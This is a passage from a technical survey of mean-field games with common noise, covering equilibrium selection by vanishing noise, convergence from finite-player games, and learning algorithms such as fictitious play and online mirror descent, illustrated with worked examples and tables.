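where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. With σ₀ = 0.1, the forecast is 0 if the average is exactly 0, 0.76 if the average is 0.02, and 0.96 if it is 0.04. The final target is almost always one of the two towns, so a forecast of 0.76 means that the crowd will go right with a probability of about 88%.

A unique equilibrium therefore determines how rational players respond to each history of shocks, but it doesn't make the outcome predictable, because the crowd can still end up on either side depending on the shocks.

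### Letting the noise shrink to zero

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom prove that, as σ₀ goes to zero, the unique equilibrium converges to a random choice, with probability 1/2 each, between the two equilibria in which everybody heads for the same town. The equilibrium in which the average stays at zero has probability zero in the limit, like the solutions of the differential equation that stay at zero for a time. The choice between towns happens very early. Over a short time t, the shocks move the average by about σ₀√t, while the players' own movement can shift it by an amount proportional to t. The shocks therefore dominate only until t is of order σ₀², after which the players' movement carries the average toward one of the towns.

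In this limit, ignoring the population raises a player's average cost by 1/4, however weak the common noise becomes. In the small-noise expansion of Ahuja, Ren and Yang, the increase is instead proportional to the square of the noise's strength, so it vanishes with the noise. Suppose σ is fixed and σ₀ is so small that a player cannot detect the common shock in its own movements. If the player cannot see the population either, its best plan is to aim for zero. Its average cost, excluding the cost of individual noise, is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a player who sees which way the population has gone.

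### Three ways to choose an equilibrium

Vanishing common noise is one way to choose among several equilibria. Another is to solve the game with N players and no common noise, then let N grow. In a finite population, the individual noises move the average as a common noise of strength σ/√N would. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom prove that this second method gives the same fair coin toss as the first. The result is a weak equilibrium, and they call its extra randomness an "endogenous common noise".

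A third method, which appears in some of the literature, selects the equilibrium with the lowest cost for each player. If we again ignore individual noise, each player's cost is 0 if the crowd stays at zero and 1/4 if it heads for a town. This method therefore selects the equilibrium in which the crowd stays at zero, which the other two methods discard.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom have a good argument against this rule. No single player can influence m₁, so adding any function of m₁ to every player's cost leaves the equilibria unchanged. If we subtract 2m₁² from the cost in the two-town game, heading for a town costs 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, and the lowest-cost rule now selects the towns, although no player has any reason to act differently.

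### When one shock is not enough

A shock that moves everybody equally is enough to leave a single equilibrium in the two-town game because possible equilibria can differ only in the population's average. Given the path of B, the population follows a bell curve of the same width in every equilibrium.

Suppose that players care about how widely the crowd is spread. They start at zero with σ = 1 and face a final penalty of c(V)(X₁ − m₁)²/2, in addition to the usual cost of moving. V is the final variance of the population around its average. The weight c(V) is 3 for variances up to 0.4, falls linearly to 0 at 0.8, and stays there. Players therefore stay close to the average if the others do. For a given weight c, their best responses produce a variance of 1/(1 + c), so an equilibrium requires V = 1/(1 + c(V)). The three solutions are 0.25, about 0.76, and 1.

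A common shock shifts the whole population without changing its spread, so all three equilibria remain for any value of σ₀. Every translation-invariant game with several equilibria also keeps them under common noise, because Lacker and Webster's method turns each equilibrium of the game without common noise into an equilibrium of the game with it.

To select between these equilibria, a shock would have to stretch and squeeze the crowd at random. Other games would need other distortions, and since distributions can differ in infinitely many ways, Delarue uses a noise with infinitely many components. Each player has a label on a circle, so the players' positions form a function on that circle. This function is the sum of a constant part and waves that rise and fall once around the circle, twice, and so on. Each of these components receives its own random shocks, and the shock to the constant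 part is the ordinary common push. An additional force smooths out differences between players with nearby labels. For a suitable class of costs, Delarue proves that the game with this noise has exactly one equilibrium, even where Lasry–Lions monotonicity fails.

The drawback of this noise is that players are no longer interchangeable. In the version with finitely many players, each one interacts with its nearest neighbours on the circle as well as with the population as a whole. Two players in the same position can have different neighbours, so a player needs to know more than its own state and the population distribution. Delarue and Ouknine (2024) write in *Intrinsic regularization by noise for 1d mean field games* that this noise "destroys the mean field structure".

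Their own construction avoids the problem for players on a line by labeling each player with its rank. It describes the population by its quantile function, which gives the position of the player at each rank, from leftmost to rightmost. The shocks act on this function, and a reflection term keeps it from decreasing, so the ranks always match the order of the positions. A player can work out its rank from its own position and the population distribution, so the label adds no information.

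Delarue and Ouknine prove that this game has a unique equilibrium from every starting distribution, and that one master policy produces all of these equilibria. They do not assume monotonicity in the population. However, the players have no individual noise, so a player's costs must be convex in its own state. The method also works only in one dimension, since players in a plane have no natural order.

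### Finite states and noise from genetics

With finitely many states, a distribution is a short list of shares, and finitely many shocks can move it in every direction. Bayraktar, Cecchin and colleagues (2021), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Wright-Fisher Common Noise*, take their noise from population genetics, where the Wright–Fisher model describes random changes in the frequency of a gene. For two states, the share p in the first follows

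dp = (flow due to the players' choices) dt + ε√(p(1 − p)) dB.

The noise fades as p approaches 0 or 1, which keeps the share in that range. With more states, each pair of states has its own shock, which moves part of the population from one to the other.

The resulting game has a unique equilibrium without any monotonicity assumption, provided the costs are regular enough and every state starts with some players. But the proof requires two unusual additions. The first is that when the share of players in a state falls below a threshold, players move there from the other states at an extra rate. This rate must be of order 1/ε², where ε is the strength of the noise, so halving the noise means quadrupling the rate.

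The second addition is a "mass" that each player carries and that multiplies its costs. A common shock changes players' masses but not their states. If it raises the share of the population in a state from 0.30 to 0.33, the mass of every player there grows by 10%. Bayraktar and colleagues also considered a more literal version, in which players occasionally jump to states drawn at random from the current population. They rejected it because the jumps would keep moving a deviating player back towards the population's distribution, which would make the game almost trivial.

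### Potential games

In *Selection by Vanishing Common Noise for Potential Finite State Mean Field Games*, Cecchin and Delarue (2020) study which equilibria remain as this noise vanishes, but only for potential games. In such a game, the costs in the different states are the derivatives of a single function of the population, called the potential. If a planner steered the whole population to minimise the cost of moving plus the potential, the optimal paths would be equilibria of the game, at least if no state empties out. But a game can also have equilibria that are not optimal for the planner, just as a function's slope can be zero at points other than its minimum.

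Every game with two states has a potential. In the two-beach game with players who like company, the final potential is −(p² + (1 − p)²)/2. That game had three equilibria when it started from an even split with two units of time left. If the split stays even, the planner's total is −0.25. If 81% of players end up on one beach, moving costs 0.073 and the final potential is −0.345, for a total of about −0.273. This total is lower, so the planner would crowd most players onto one of the beaches.

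Cecchin and Delarue prove that, as the noise vanishes, only equilibria that are optimal for the planner remain. In the beach game, this rules out the even split. For almost every starting time and distribution, the planner has a single best path, so the noise selects a single equilibrium.

This theorem needed another addition to the game because the original Wright–Fisher noise destroys the potential structure. Cecchin and Delarue restore that structure with an extra cost built from the solution of the planner's noisy problem. They show that the cost's effect vanishes along with the noise if the push away from empty states is suitably adjusted. They could not determine the limit for the original noise without this cost.

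### The linear-quadratic result of 2026

Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, obtain the same kind of selection with a much simpler construction. The players have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but their targets can depend nonlinearly on the population average, as in the two-town game. The common noise is an ordinary shock that pushes every player equally.

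Cecchin and Dianetti also cover games with N players and no common noise. Such a game does not itself have a potential, but they show that its players' average position in equilibrium solves a planner's problem with noise of strength σ/√N and an additional cost of order 1/N. Both vanish as N grows, leaving the planner's problem for the limiting game. Vanishing common noise leads to the same problem, and in both cases only the planner's optimal paths remain.

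In the two-town game, the planner minimises

½∫₀¹ (speed of the average)² dt + m₁²/2 − Γ(m₁),

where Γ(m) is 2m² for m between −1/4 and 1/4 and |m| − 1/8 beyond. (The theorem strictly requires rounding off the corners of τ, which does not affect the numbers here.)

| Starting average | Final average in equilibrium | Cost to each player | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
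| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.36 | −0.015 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.215 |

The third column leaves out the cost of individual noise. When the crowd starts at 0.2, both limits select the equilibrium in which it continues to the right. The lowest-cost rule would instead select the one in which it turns back and finishes slightly left of zero.

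When the planner has several optimal paths, symmetry can determine how likely each one is. If the population starts at zero, the two towns are equally likely. Cecchin and Dianetti also study a game in several dimensions where players want to move away from the origin together but have no preferred direction. This game has infinitely many equilibria, and in the limit the population moves in a direction chosen uniformly at random.

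Cecchin and Dianetti prove which equilibria the N-player game selects for a class of games, in any number of dimensions and for almost every starting average. Before their paper, this had been proved for only two examples, the game of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom and a game with two states. The N-player theorem of Cecchin and Dianetti concerns open-loop equilibria, in which players respond to the random shocks but not to one another's deviations. The corresponding statement for potential games in general is still a conjecture.

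### Designed noise and real shocks

The linear-quadratic theorems use a plausible shock, such as a change in the weather that pushes everyone the same way, but their equilibrium would be hard to play when the noise is weak. With σ₀ = 0.1, the forecast in the two-town game goes from −0.76 to 0.76 as the average moves from −0.02 to 0.02. Players who could measure the average only to within 0.05 could not follow this rule at the start, when the crowd is choosing its direction.

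The more general uniqueness theorems use noise designed to produce uniqueness. Some require an independent shock to every wave in the quantile function, and others require a force that refills empty states more strongly when the noise is weaker. Real shocks such as recessions and storms don't have these features. They often have only a few dimensions, and the game with three possible spreads shows that such a shock can leave every equilibrium in place. These theorems therefore give little reason to expect that aggregate shocks alone will give a real game a unique equilibrium.

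There is a better case for using them to select equilibria. When a game has several equilibria, it is reasonable for a modeller to discard those that a tiny disturbance would destroy. This is convincing only if different kinds of disturbance lead to the same selection. In the linear-quadratic potential games, an ordinary common shock and the residual noise of a finite population leave only equilibria that satisfy the same criterion, and the designed noise for finite-state games also leads to that criterion. Cecchin and Delarue acknowledge that simply imposing the planner's criterion "would make little sense", and they regard a proof based on games with finitely many players as the most convincing justification. The 2026 result provides such a proof for the class of games it covers.

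The probabilities of the surviving equilibria are less robust than the list of which ones survive. With σ₀ = 0.1, moving the starting average in the two-town game from 0 to 0.02 raises the probability of going right from 50% to 88%. The criterion also requires a potential, which games with more than two states or dimensions often lack. For those games, Cecchin and Dianetti say it is still largely an open question which equilibria are informative about a large finite population.

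## Limit theorems: from finitely many players to a continuum

Real populations are finite, so results about a mean-field game matter only if they carry over to games with N players. In *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, Fischer (2017) separates two questions: how much one player can gain by deviating when all N players adopt a mean-field equilibrium policy, and whether the population approaches a mean-field equilibrium as N grows when they play a Nash equilibrium of the N-player game.

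The answers can differ. In the two-town game without common noise, players who all aim for the midpoint between the towns are close to an equilibrium when N is large. But in the true N-player equilibria, the crowd goes to one of the towns.

### How much one deviator can gain

In the one-move game, a player starts at x = Z + d, moves by a, and incurs a cost of a²/2 + (x + a − M)²/2. With N players, M is the average of their final positions. The table gives the expected gain of a player who knows the shock Z and every starting position and deviates while all the others follow a given rule. For comparison, the cost in the informed equilibrium was 0.25.

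| Rule that the others use | 10 players | 30 players | 100 players | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(x − Z)/2, which responds to the shock | 0.0075 | 0.0022 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| −(x − x̄)/2, where x̄ is the average starting position | 0.0006 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 | 0 |
| −x/3, which uses only the player's own position | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.056 |

When every player responds to the shock, the crowd gathers around Z wherever Z is, and a deviating player can exploit only two small effects. First, its own position has weight 1/N in M, so moving shifts M slightly. Second, the other players' individual randomness doesn't cancel exactly, which leaves M about 1/(2√N) away from Z. The loss from this error is proportional to its square, so it is only about 1/N.

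Players who respond to the actual average x̄ avoid most of the second problem, and the gain from deviating falls to about 1/(16N²). In the last row, the deviator exploits the shock itself, so adding players does not reduce that gain.

When N is large, conditional propagation of chaos implies that the distribution of players who share a noise-dependent policy is close to the conditional law μ. A player who deviates changes that distribution directly by about 1/N, and the other players' states shift by a comparable amount if their motion depends smoothly on the distribution. The deviator therefore faces almost the same random path μ as in the mean-field game, and no plan does better against that path than the equilibrium policy.

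*Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2021) proves that a player's gain from deviating goes to zero as the number of players grows, if each player applies the equilibrium policy to its own state and to a signal that everybody sees. The signal can be B alone in a strong equilibrium, but it must also include μ in a weak one, because the players have to coordinate on randomness that B doesn't contain. The proof assumes that the motion and rewards are bounded, the drift changes gradually with the distribution, and the players start independently, and it does not give a rate of convergence.

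The N-player guarantee in Djete and Touzi's *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) is stronger in one respect, but it does not cover common noise. All noises in their model are independent, and the population follows a fixed path. Their "conditional law" is conditional on a player's own starting state, not on a shared shock. They recall that Huang, Malhamé and Caines had already bounded a player's gain from deviating by a multiple of 1/√N in such games. But most earlier bounds apply to the average gain over starting states, so a few players with unusual starting states could still gain a lot.

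Djete and Touzi prove that, for suitable δ, the largest gain among all players who start within a distance N^δ of the origin goes to zero. If players interact through an average, any δ below 1 works. Some restriction is natural in this case, because a player who starts at a distance N shifts the average by about 1. With common noise, a gain that is small on average could be large after a rare crash, so one would also want a guarantee for each history of shocks. Their theorem leaves open whether such a guarantee holds.

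### Reacting to states or only to noises

The second question depends on what the N players can react to. In open-loop play, each player's action is a function of the starting states and the noises, so the others' actions don't change when one player deviates. In closed-loop play, actions are functions of the players' states. A deviation changes the deviator's state, and the other players may respond.

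Suppose that players control their speed α, pay α²/2 per unit of time, and finally pay half the squared distance between their own position and the average position of the others. If g is that distance with one unit of time left, a player closes it at a speed of

g(N − 1)/(2N − 1) in the open-loop equilibrium, and g(N − 1)/(2N) in the closed-loop one.

These formulas hold for any strength of the individual and common noise.

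| Number of players | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333g | 0.250g |
| 10 | 0.474g | 0.450g |
| 100 | 0.497g | 0.495g |
| Limit | 0.500g | 0.500g |

Players make less effort in the closed-loop equilibrium because the others move toward any player who lags behind. This hardly matters in a large population, since one player's position barely changes where the others want to go.

Players who react to each other can also make threats. Wind-power producers might all hold back capacity to keep the price high, and agree to flood the market if anybody builds more. Lacker and Le Flem warn that if players can observe each other's actions, such punishments can sustain many N-player equilibria that no mean-field equilibrium approximates. They rule this out by letting players observe only states and by giving each player individual noise, so that extra capacity at one site might be due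 to good luck rather than a broken agreement.

Closed-loop play is often more realistic than open-loop play, but it makes convergence much harder to prove. When Lacker and Le Flem wrote their paper, the open-loop case was already well understood, including with common noise.

### Inserting the master equation into the N-player game

Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove closed-loop convergence by using the solution U of the master equation as an approximate solution of the N-player game. Let vⁱ(t, x₁, …, x_N) be the expected remaining cost of player i in equilibrium, and let μ⁻ⁱ be the distribution of the other N − 1 players. For players on a line who pay α²/2 for moving, the equilibrium satisfies

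−∂ₜvⁱ = ½σ² Σⱼ ∂²vⁱ/∂xⱼ² + ½σ₀² Σⱼ Σₖ ∂²vⁱ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ − ½(∂vⁱ/∂xᵢ)² − Σ_{j≠i} (∂vʲ/∂xⱼ)(∂vⁱ/∂xⱼ) + F(xᵢ, μ⁻ⁱ),

with vⁱ = G(xᵢ, μ⁻ⁱ) at time T. There is one such equation for each player. The sum over j ≠ i couples them, because player i's future cost depends on how the others will move. With 30 players on a line, each unknown is a function of time and 30 positions.

Now try uⁱ = U(t, xᵢ, μ⁻ⁱ) in place of vⁱ. Moving one other player changes μ⁻ⁱ only slightly, so ∂uⁱ/∂xⱼ is of order 1/N. Most terms cancel because U solves the master equation, and two small errors remain:

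- The individual noises add second derivatives in μ that the master equation leaves out. Together they are of order 1/N.
- In the master equation every player reacts to the same distribution, but in the N-player game player j reacts to μ⁻ʲ, which differs from μ⁻ⁱ by about 1/N. This affects about N terms, each of which already contains a factor 1/N, so the total is again of order 1/N.

The common noise adds no error at this step, since the master equation already includes its terms.

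The functions uⁱ thus almost solve the N-player equations, but this doesn't yet make them close to the true costs vⁱ. Cardaliaguet and colleagues compare the two along the players' equilibrium paths, where the difference can grow only at a limited rate. They obtain

(1/N) Σᵢ |vⁱ(t, x₁, …, x_N) − U(t, xᵢ, μᴺ)| ≤ C/N,

where C does not depend on N. The game in the last table is played on a line instead of a circle, so their theorem does not cover it, but it shows the same rate. With one unit of time left, the part of the cost that comes from the distance g is g²/4 in the limit and (1 − 1/N)g²/4 in the closed-loop game.

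A second estimate concerns the players' paths. Let Xⁱ be player i's path in the N-player equilibrium, and let Yⁱ be its path under the limiting policy, with the same starting point and the same noises. Then

E[ max over t of |Xⁱ_t − Yⁱ_t| ] ≤ C N^(−1/(d+8)),

where d is the dimension of a player's state. Given B, the paths Yⁱ are independent of one another, so this estimate also gives conditional propagation of chaos for players in equilibrium. It is notable that players who could respond to each individual opponent end up, in the limit, responding only to the distribution.

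The convergence argument itself needs only a sufficiently smooth U, not monotonicity, but requiring that smoothness still limits it to games with a unique mean-field equilibrium.

### Convergence without uniqueness

Lacker and Le Flem instead use compactness to show that, for any sequence of approximate closed-loop equilibria in which the possible gain from deviating goes to zero as N grows, the joint distributions of μᴺ and B have convergent subsequences. In each limit, the population moves as if a typical player used some policy α* based on its own state and the histories of μ and B. They must then show that α* is a best response.

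Suppose another policy β did better in the limit. Let each of the N players switch to β in turn, while the others keep their original strategies. Since the players were almost in equilibrium, they cannot gain much on average from these deviations. The proof would be finished if the deviating players' average reward approached the reward from β in the mean-field game. But in closed-loop play, each deviation can set off a different chain of reactions.

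Lacker and Le Flem avoid this problem by reweighting the original game instead of following the reactions. Suppose noise alone takes a player to a standard normal position x. If the player also moves at speed 1 for one unit of time, that position becomes e^(x − 1/2) times as likely. We can therefore calculate the average result of moving by applying this weight to the paths of players moved only by noise. The same method gives player k a weight equal to how many times as likely its path would have been under β. Changes in the other players' actions need no further correction, because their strategies as functions of the states haven't changed.

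Each player now has a state and a weight, so a single N-player system describes all N experiments. As N grows, the weighted distribution satisfies the equation for one player who uses β while the population keeps following μ. The average reward in the experiments therefore converges to the reward from using β in the mean-field game, and β cannot yield a higher reward than α*.

The limit may be a weak equilibrium, and different subsequences may converge to different ones. If the weak equilibrium is unique, as it is under suitable monotonicity conditions, the whole sequence converges to it. The reweighting requires individual noise in every direction. The proof also needs a compact set of actions, which excludes the usual linear-quadratic games, where players can move arbitrarily fast. Common noise is not required, but its strength must be constant.

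### Doing without the public signal

Lacker and Le Flem also show that every weak equilibrium is a limit of approximate N-player equilibria, as long as players can use the common signal described above. Djete's *Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise* (2021) shows that ordinary closed-loop policies, which respond to the histories of the players' states, are enough without the signal.

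This result requires common noise that moves the population in every direction. Players can largely reconstruct such shocks by watching the population. Djete also proves that every weak equilibrium is a limit of approximate strong ones. Intuitively, a fine detail of B's path, such as a late binary digit, can replace a public coin toss. This somewhat weakens the objection of Bayraktar and colleagues that weak equilibria contain unexplained randomness, at least here and if one accepts slightly suboptimal policies.

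In Djete's games, players may also respond to the distribution of each other's actions. Approximate open-loop and closed-loop equilibria have the same set of limits in these games, so the difference in the last table was not special to that example. For large populations, a modeller can choose whichever form is easier to analyse.

The converse still has two restrictions. Djete's policies may need the whole history of the states, and neither paper shows that the current states are always enough. The theorems also concern approximate equilibria, and some mean-field equilibria are not limits of exact N-player equilibria, as in the two-town game.

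### A few dozen players

These theorems give little numerical guidance for a market with 30 firms. The compactness proofs contain no rate, so a modeller cannot use them to determine whether 30 players are enough or 30,000 are needed. The master-equation estimates do contain rates, but the constant C depends on the derivatives of an unknown function U. C can also grow exponentially with the horizon, because the proofs allow early errors to compound. For example, if errors can grow at a rate of 2 per unit of time, they can grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over a horizon of 5.

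The bound on the players' paths would be weak even with C = 1. In one dimension it would be N^(−1/9), which is 0.69 for 30 players and falls to 0.1 only at a billion players. The actual error may be far smaller than this upper bound. In the one-move game, one of 10 players who respond to the shock could reduce its cost by only about 3% by deviating. But that figure comes from an exact solution, and a modeller who has one doesn't need a general theorem.

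A policy can also be nearly optimal even when the limit predicts rare events badly. In the interbank model with ρ = 0.2, a systemic event was more than a hundred times as likely with 10 banks as in the limit, because 10 banks are too few for their individual shocks to average out.

Real firms also differ from one another, and these differences remain as the number of firms grows. Cont and Hu (2026), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, divide different players into groups and treat the members of each group as identical. Their error bound has one part for the finite size of the groups and another for the differences within them. Smaller groups can be more uniform, but individual luck averages out less in them. Cont and Hu solve an optimisation problem to find the grouping with the smallest bound.

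## Computer experiments: policies that see the population against policies that do not

Most mean-field games have no formula for their equilibrium, so to find it, researchers simulate the game repeatedly and adjust the players' policy after each round. These experiments also give an idea of how much players lose by ignoring the population in games too complicated to solve by hand.

### Learning by playing the same game again

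In the earlier game, visitors choose once between two beaches, and each visitor's reward is minus the share of the population on the beach they chose, so the only equilibrium is an even split. The table shows the share of visitors on the first beach under three learning rules, all starting from 60%.

| Round | Respond to the last population | Fictitious play (average so far) | Online mirror descent |
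|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 53.3% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 52% | 50.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 46% | 50.0% |

Visitors who respond to the last round all go to the beach that was emptier, so they never settle. In fictitious play, they respond to the average of all past populations. Everybody still goes to the same beach in each round, but round n has only weight 1/n in the average, so the average settles.

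Online mirror descent keeps a running score for every action. After each round it adds Q/τ to the score, where Q is what the action would have earned and τ sets the step size. Visitors then choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores. With τ = 1, as in the table, the distance from an even split roughly halves each round, whereas in fictitious play it shrinks only like 1/n. But if τ is below 0.25, the steps are too large and the crowd keeps overshooting.

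In a game with many steps, Q becomes the expected reward from now to the end for a player who takes a given action in a given state and then follows the current policy. Mirror descent only has to evaluate that policy, while fictitious play has to find a best response in every round, which takes more work. Fictitious play also has to average past policies, weighting each one in each state by the number of players who were in that state when everyone used it. Otherwise, the average policy would not reproduce the average population.

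*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, by Sarah Perrin and colleagues, gave the first convergence proof for such a learning method under common noise. In an idealised version with continuous updates, the exploitability φ satisfies dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t, so ten times as much play reduces it at least tenfold. For separate rounds, they conjecture a slower rate of 1/√t. In *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021) proved that the continuous version of mirror descent also converges, including under common noise. In their experiments, mirror descent was significantly faster than fictitious play.

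Both proofs assume Lasry–Lions monotonicity, which excludes games where players prefer to be near each other. Meynard (2026), in *Learning controls in mean field games*, proves convergence under common noise for potential games without this assumption. In this version, players average their past actions instead of past populations. If everyone ran to the left town in one round and to the right town in the next, the average population would be split between the towns, but a player who averaged the two actions would stay in the middle. Meynard therefore requires each player's costs to be convex in its own state and action, so that the average of two plans never costs more than the average of their costs. The procedure approaches the set of equilibria, defined in the relaxed sense used in the existence proofs, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

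Meynard also considers a planner who controls the whole population and improves the plan in small steps, using only local information about the costs. In a potential game, this too leads to an equilibrium, though not necessarily to the planner's best plan.

### Giving the policy more to look at

With common noise, Perrin and colleagues use policies that depend on the noise, and they track and average the population separately for each history of shocks. In the two-beach game with a possible storm, for example, the average after a storm has to exclude the rounds without one, because players never face a mixture of the two. This method is exact, but the number of histories soon becomes unmanageable. *Signatured Deep Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2021) uses the signature of the noise path, a list of repeated integrals that begins with simple quantities such as the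 path's total change, because a few of these numbers can replace a long record.

A population-dependent policy can't be stored in a table, because no table can have a row for every possible distribution. The usual solution is a neural network whose inputs are the time, the player's state and the share of players in every state. Using networks makes both learning methods harder to apply. Fictitious play needs an average of past policies, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their outputs. Mirror descent needs the sum of all past action values, which seems to require keeping every past network.

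For mirror descent, Wu and colleagues adapt a trick from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The logarithm of the last policy equals the accumulated score minus a number that is the same for every action. Adding τ times this logarithm to the newest values therefore gives the same choice probabilities as summing all the past values, so one network is enough.

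For fictitious play, Lambrecht and Laurière keep the networks from all rounds and simulate the average population under many random shocks. They then train one more network until a population that uses it follows the same path under the same shocks.

### Unseen starting distributions are not shocks

Wu and colleagues train each method on five starting distributions and measure exploitability on five others. In two of the games, players try to avoid one another on an 11 × 11 grid, laid out as either a single room or four connected rooms. In the beach-bar game, players want to be close to a bar but away from the crowd. In the linear-quadratic game, they want to be close to the population average.

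| Game | Fictitious play without μ | Fictitious play with μ | Mirror descent without μ | Mirror descent with μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 135.32 | 84.76 | 163.42 | 78.2 |
| Four rooms | 146.45 | 72.66 | 159.67 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.24 | 40.12 | 61.71 | 22.05 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 22.78 | 0 | 8.20 |

The table tests whether a policy works from a starting distribution that was not used in training. It does not test the effect of common noise, because Wu and several of the same colleagues had already published these numbers in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the games have no common noise. A policy without μ has no information about where the population started, so it has to apply the same time-dependent rule for every starting distribution.

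The two mirror-descent columns give the cleanest comparison, because the methods differ only in whether the network receives μ. Adding μ lowers exploitability by 52% in one room, 62% in four rooms and 64% at the beach bar. Exploitability scales with each game's rewards, so the raw values mean little without such ratios. None of the policies with μ is close to an equilibrium on the test distributions, and their exploitability is much higher than in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and too little training data.

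In the linear-quadratic game, adding μ makes the result worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving is small there, so a policy without μ can send every player to the same fixed position from any start. The zeros could also arise if the test distributions had nearly the same average, because the equilibrium depends on the distribution only through its average. In either case μ adds nothing useful, and the larger network is harder to train. A common shock would move the average during the game, as in the interbank model, where a single bank that ignored the average did much worse. The zeros are therefore not evidence that players can ignore the population when there are shocks.

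Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to a shock, in which a group of newcomers joins a population of 500 halfway through the exploration game. The population still spread out evenly after 200 players joined, but not after 2,500 did, partly because too little time was left and partly because the network had been trained only on populations that spread out gradually from one area. A policy that takes μ as input can therefore still fail when a disturbance produces a distribution unlike those in its training.

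### Two games with real common noise

Wu and colleagues do test common noise in two other games. In a beach-bar game with 11 positions, the bar randomly either closes or stays open midway through. In a linear-quadratic game with about 100 positions, a shared current pushes everybody one way for eight steps, stops until step 20, and then pushes them back. The two directions can also be reversed. The policy receives μ and the shocks so far, with zeros in place of future shocks.

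Under the trained policies, the population adapts to the noise. In the linear-quadratic game, players gather around their average while drifting with the common noise, which is sensible because resisting a push that affects everyone wastes effort. Fictitious play and mirror descent converge at about the same rate in this game.

However, each game has only two possible shock histories. In the linear-quadratic game, the first push reveals all the later ones, so a policy that depends only on time and the direction of the first push would be enough. The experiments show that the algorithm can use information about a shock. They don't test it on the large number of histories that makes common noise difficult, or separate the value of seeing μ from the value of seeing the shocks.

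### Imitating players who respond to the population

Lambrecht and Laurière run a more direct comparison, with far more varied shocks. They first compute an approximate equilibrium in which players respond to μ, and call players who follow its policy experts. Two learners then watch the experts without knowing the experts' rewards. One learns a population-dependent policy and the other a population-independent one. For each policy, they ask how much a single learner loses when everyone else is an expert, and how exploitable the policy would be if everybody used it.

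The answers can be very different, as their simplest game shows. Players have two locations, and each pays the share of the population at its own. At every step, a player goes where it chooses with probability 1 − η. Otherwise a shared force moves it to the first location with probability

ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)),

where p is the current share there and e is a common shock between 0 and 1. With e = 0.5, the force preserves the current shares. With e = 0.8, it turns a share of 60% into 86% among the players it moves, and with e = 0.2 into 27%.

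Suppose that η = 1/2, that all values of e are equally likely, and that 80% of players are at the first location. Of the players it moves, the force sends 72% there on average. In equilibrium, 28% of players choose the first location, which makes the expected share there one half. Both choices are then equally good, so a single player who ignores the population and tosses a coin loses nothing while the others play the equilibrium. If everybody tosses a coin, the expected share at the first location is 61%, and the population is exploitable because one player could gain about 0.05 in that step by choosing the second.

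### How imitation errors grow

Lambrecht and Laurière derive bounds for both cases. Let δ_a be the average difference between the action probabilities of learner and expert, measured in the populations that experts produce and taken at the worst step. If rewards never exceed r per step and the game has H steps, a single learner among experts loses at most

r H² δ_a.

When everybody uses the learned policy, small errors can feed on themselves. A slightly wrong action shifts the population, and players then respond to the wrong population and shift it further. If g_n is the gap between the two populations at step n, then

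g_{n+1} ≤ (1 + L) g_n + δ_a,

where L adds up how strongly policies and players' motion can respond to a change in μ. The bound on exploitability therefore contains the factor (1 + L)^H, which is exponential in the horizon.

An alternative is to compare whole distributions. Let δ_d be the difference between the state-action distributions of a population of learners and a population of experts, again at the worst step. Exploitability is then at most δ_d times a quadratic polynomial in H.

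Suppose H = 50, r = 1, policies and motion each contribute 0.1 to L, and rewards change with μ at a rate of at most 1. The bound on exploitability is then about 960,000 δ_a for copied actions and 1,665 δ_d for matched distributions. Exploitability cannot exceed 100 in such a game, so the first bound is informative only when δ_a is below about 0.0001, and the second only when δ_d is below about 0.06.

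Matching distributions does not by itself stop errors from growing. A tiny δ_a can still lead to a large δ_d, and the second bound is tighter because it measures the gap after that growth. A learner should therefore be tested in a population of learners like itself, and not only on how well it predicts what experts do.

### Three kinds of shock

The experiments cover the two-location game and two larger ones.

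| | Two locations | Beach bar | Night clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2 | 20, in a circle | 20, in a circle |
| Players want | to avoid the crowd | to be near the bar but not in a crowd | to be near a club and near one another |
| Common shock | changes the shares among players moved by the force | can displace everybody at a position, separately for each position | displaces everybody at two neighbouring positions |
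| Values of η (frequency or size of shocks) | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775, 1 |
| Values of a second parameter | 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.1, 0.575, 1.05, 1.525, 2 |

The second parameter controls how extreme the shocks are in the two-location game, how much players dislike crowds in the beach-bar game, and how much they want to be near the population's average position in the night-club game. Each game has 25 combinations of settings. For each combination, Lambrecht and Laurière repeat the whole procedure, from computing the experts to measuring the learners, five times.

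In the two-location game, the learners train on 2,000 simulated games with 100 experts each. The population-dependent learner estimates what experts do at a given p by averaging their choices at nearby values of p. In the larger games, 40 rounds of fictitious play produce the experts, and both learners are small neural networks trained on the behavior of 1,000 simulated players.

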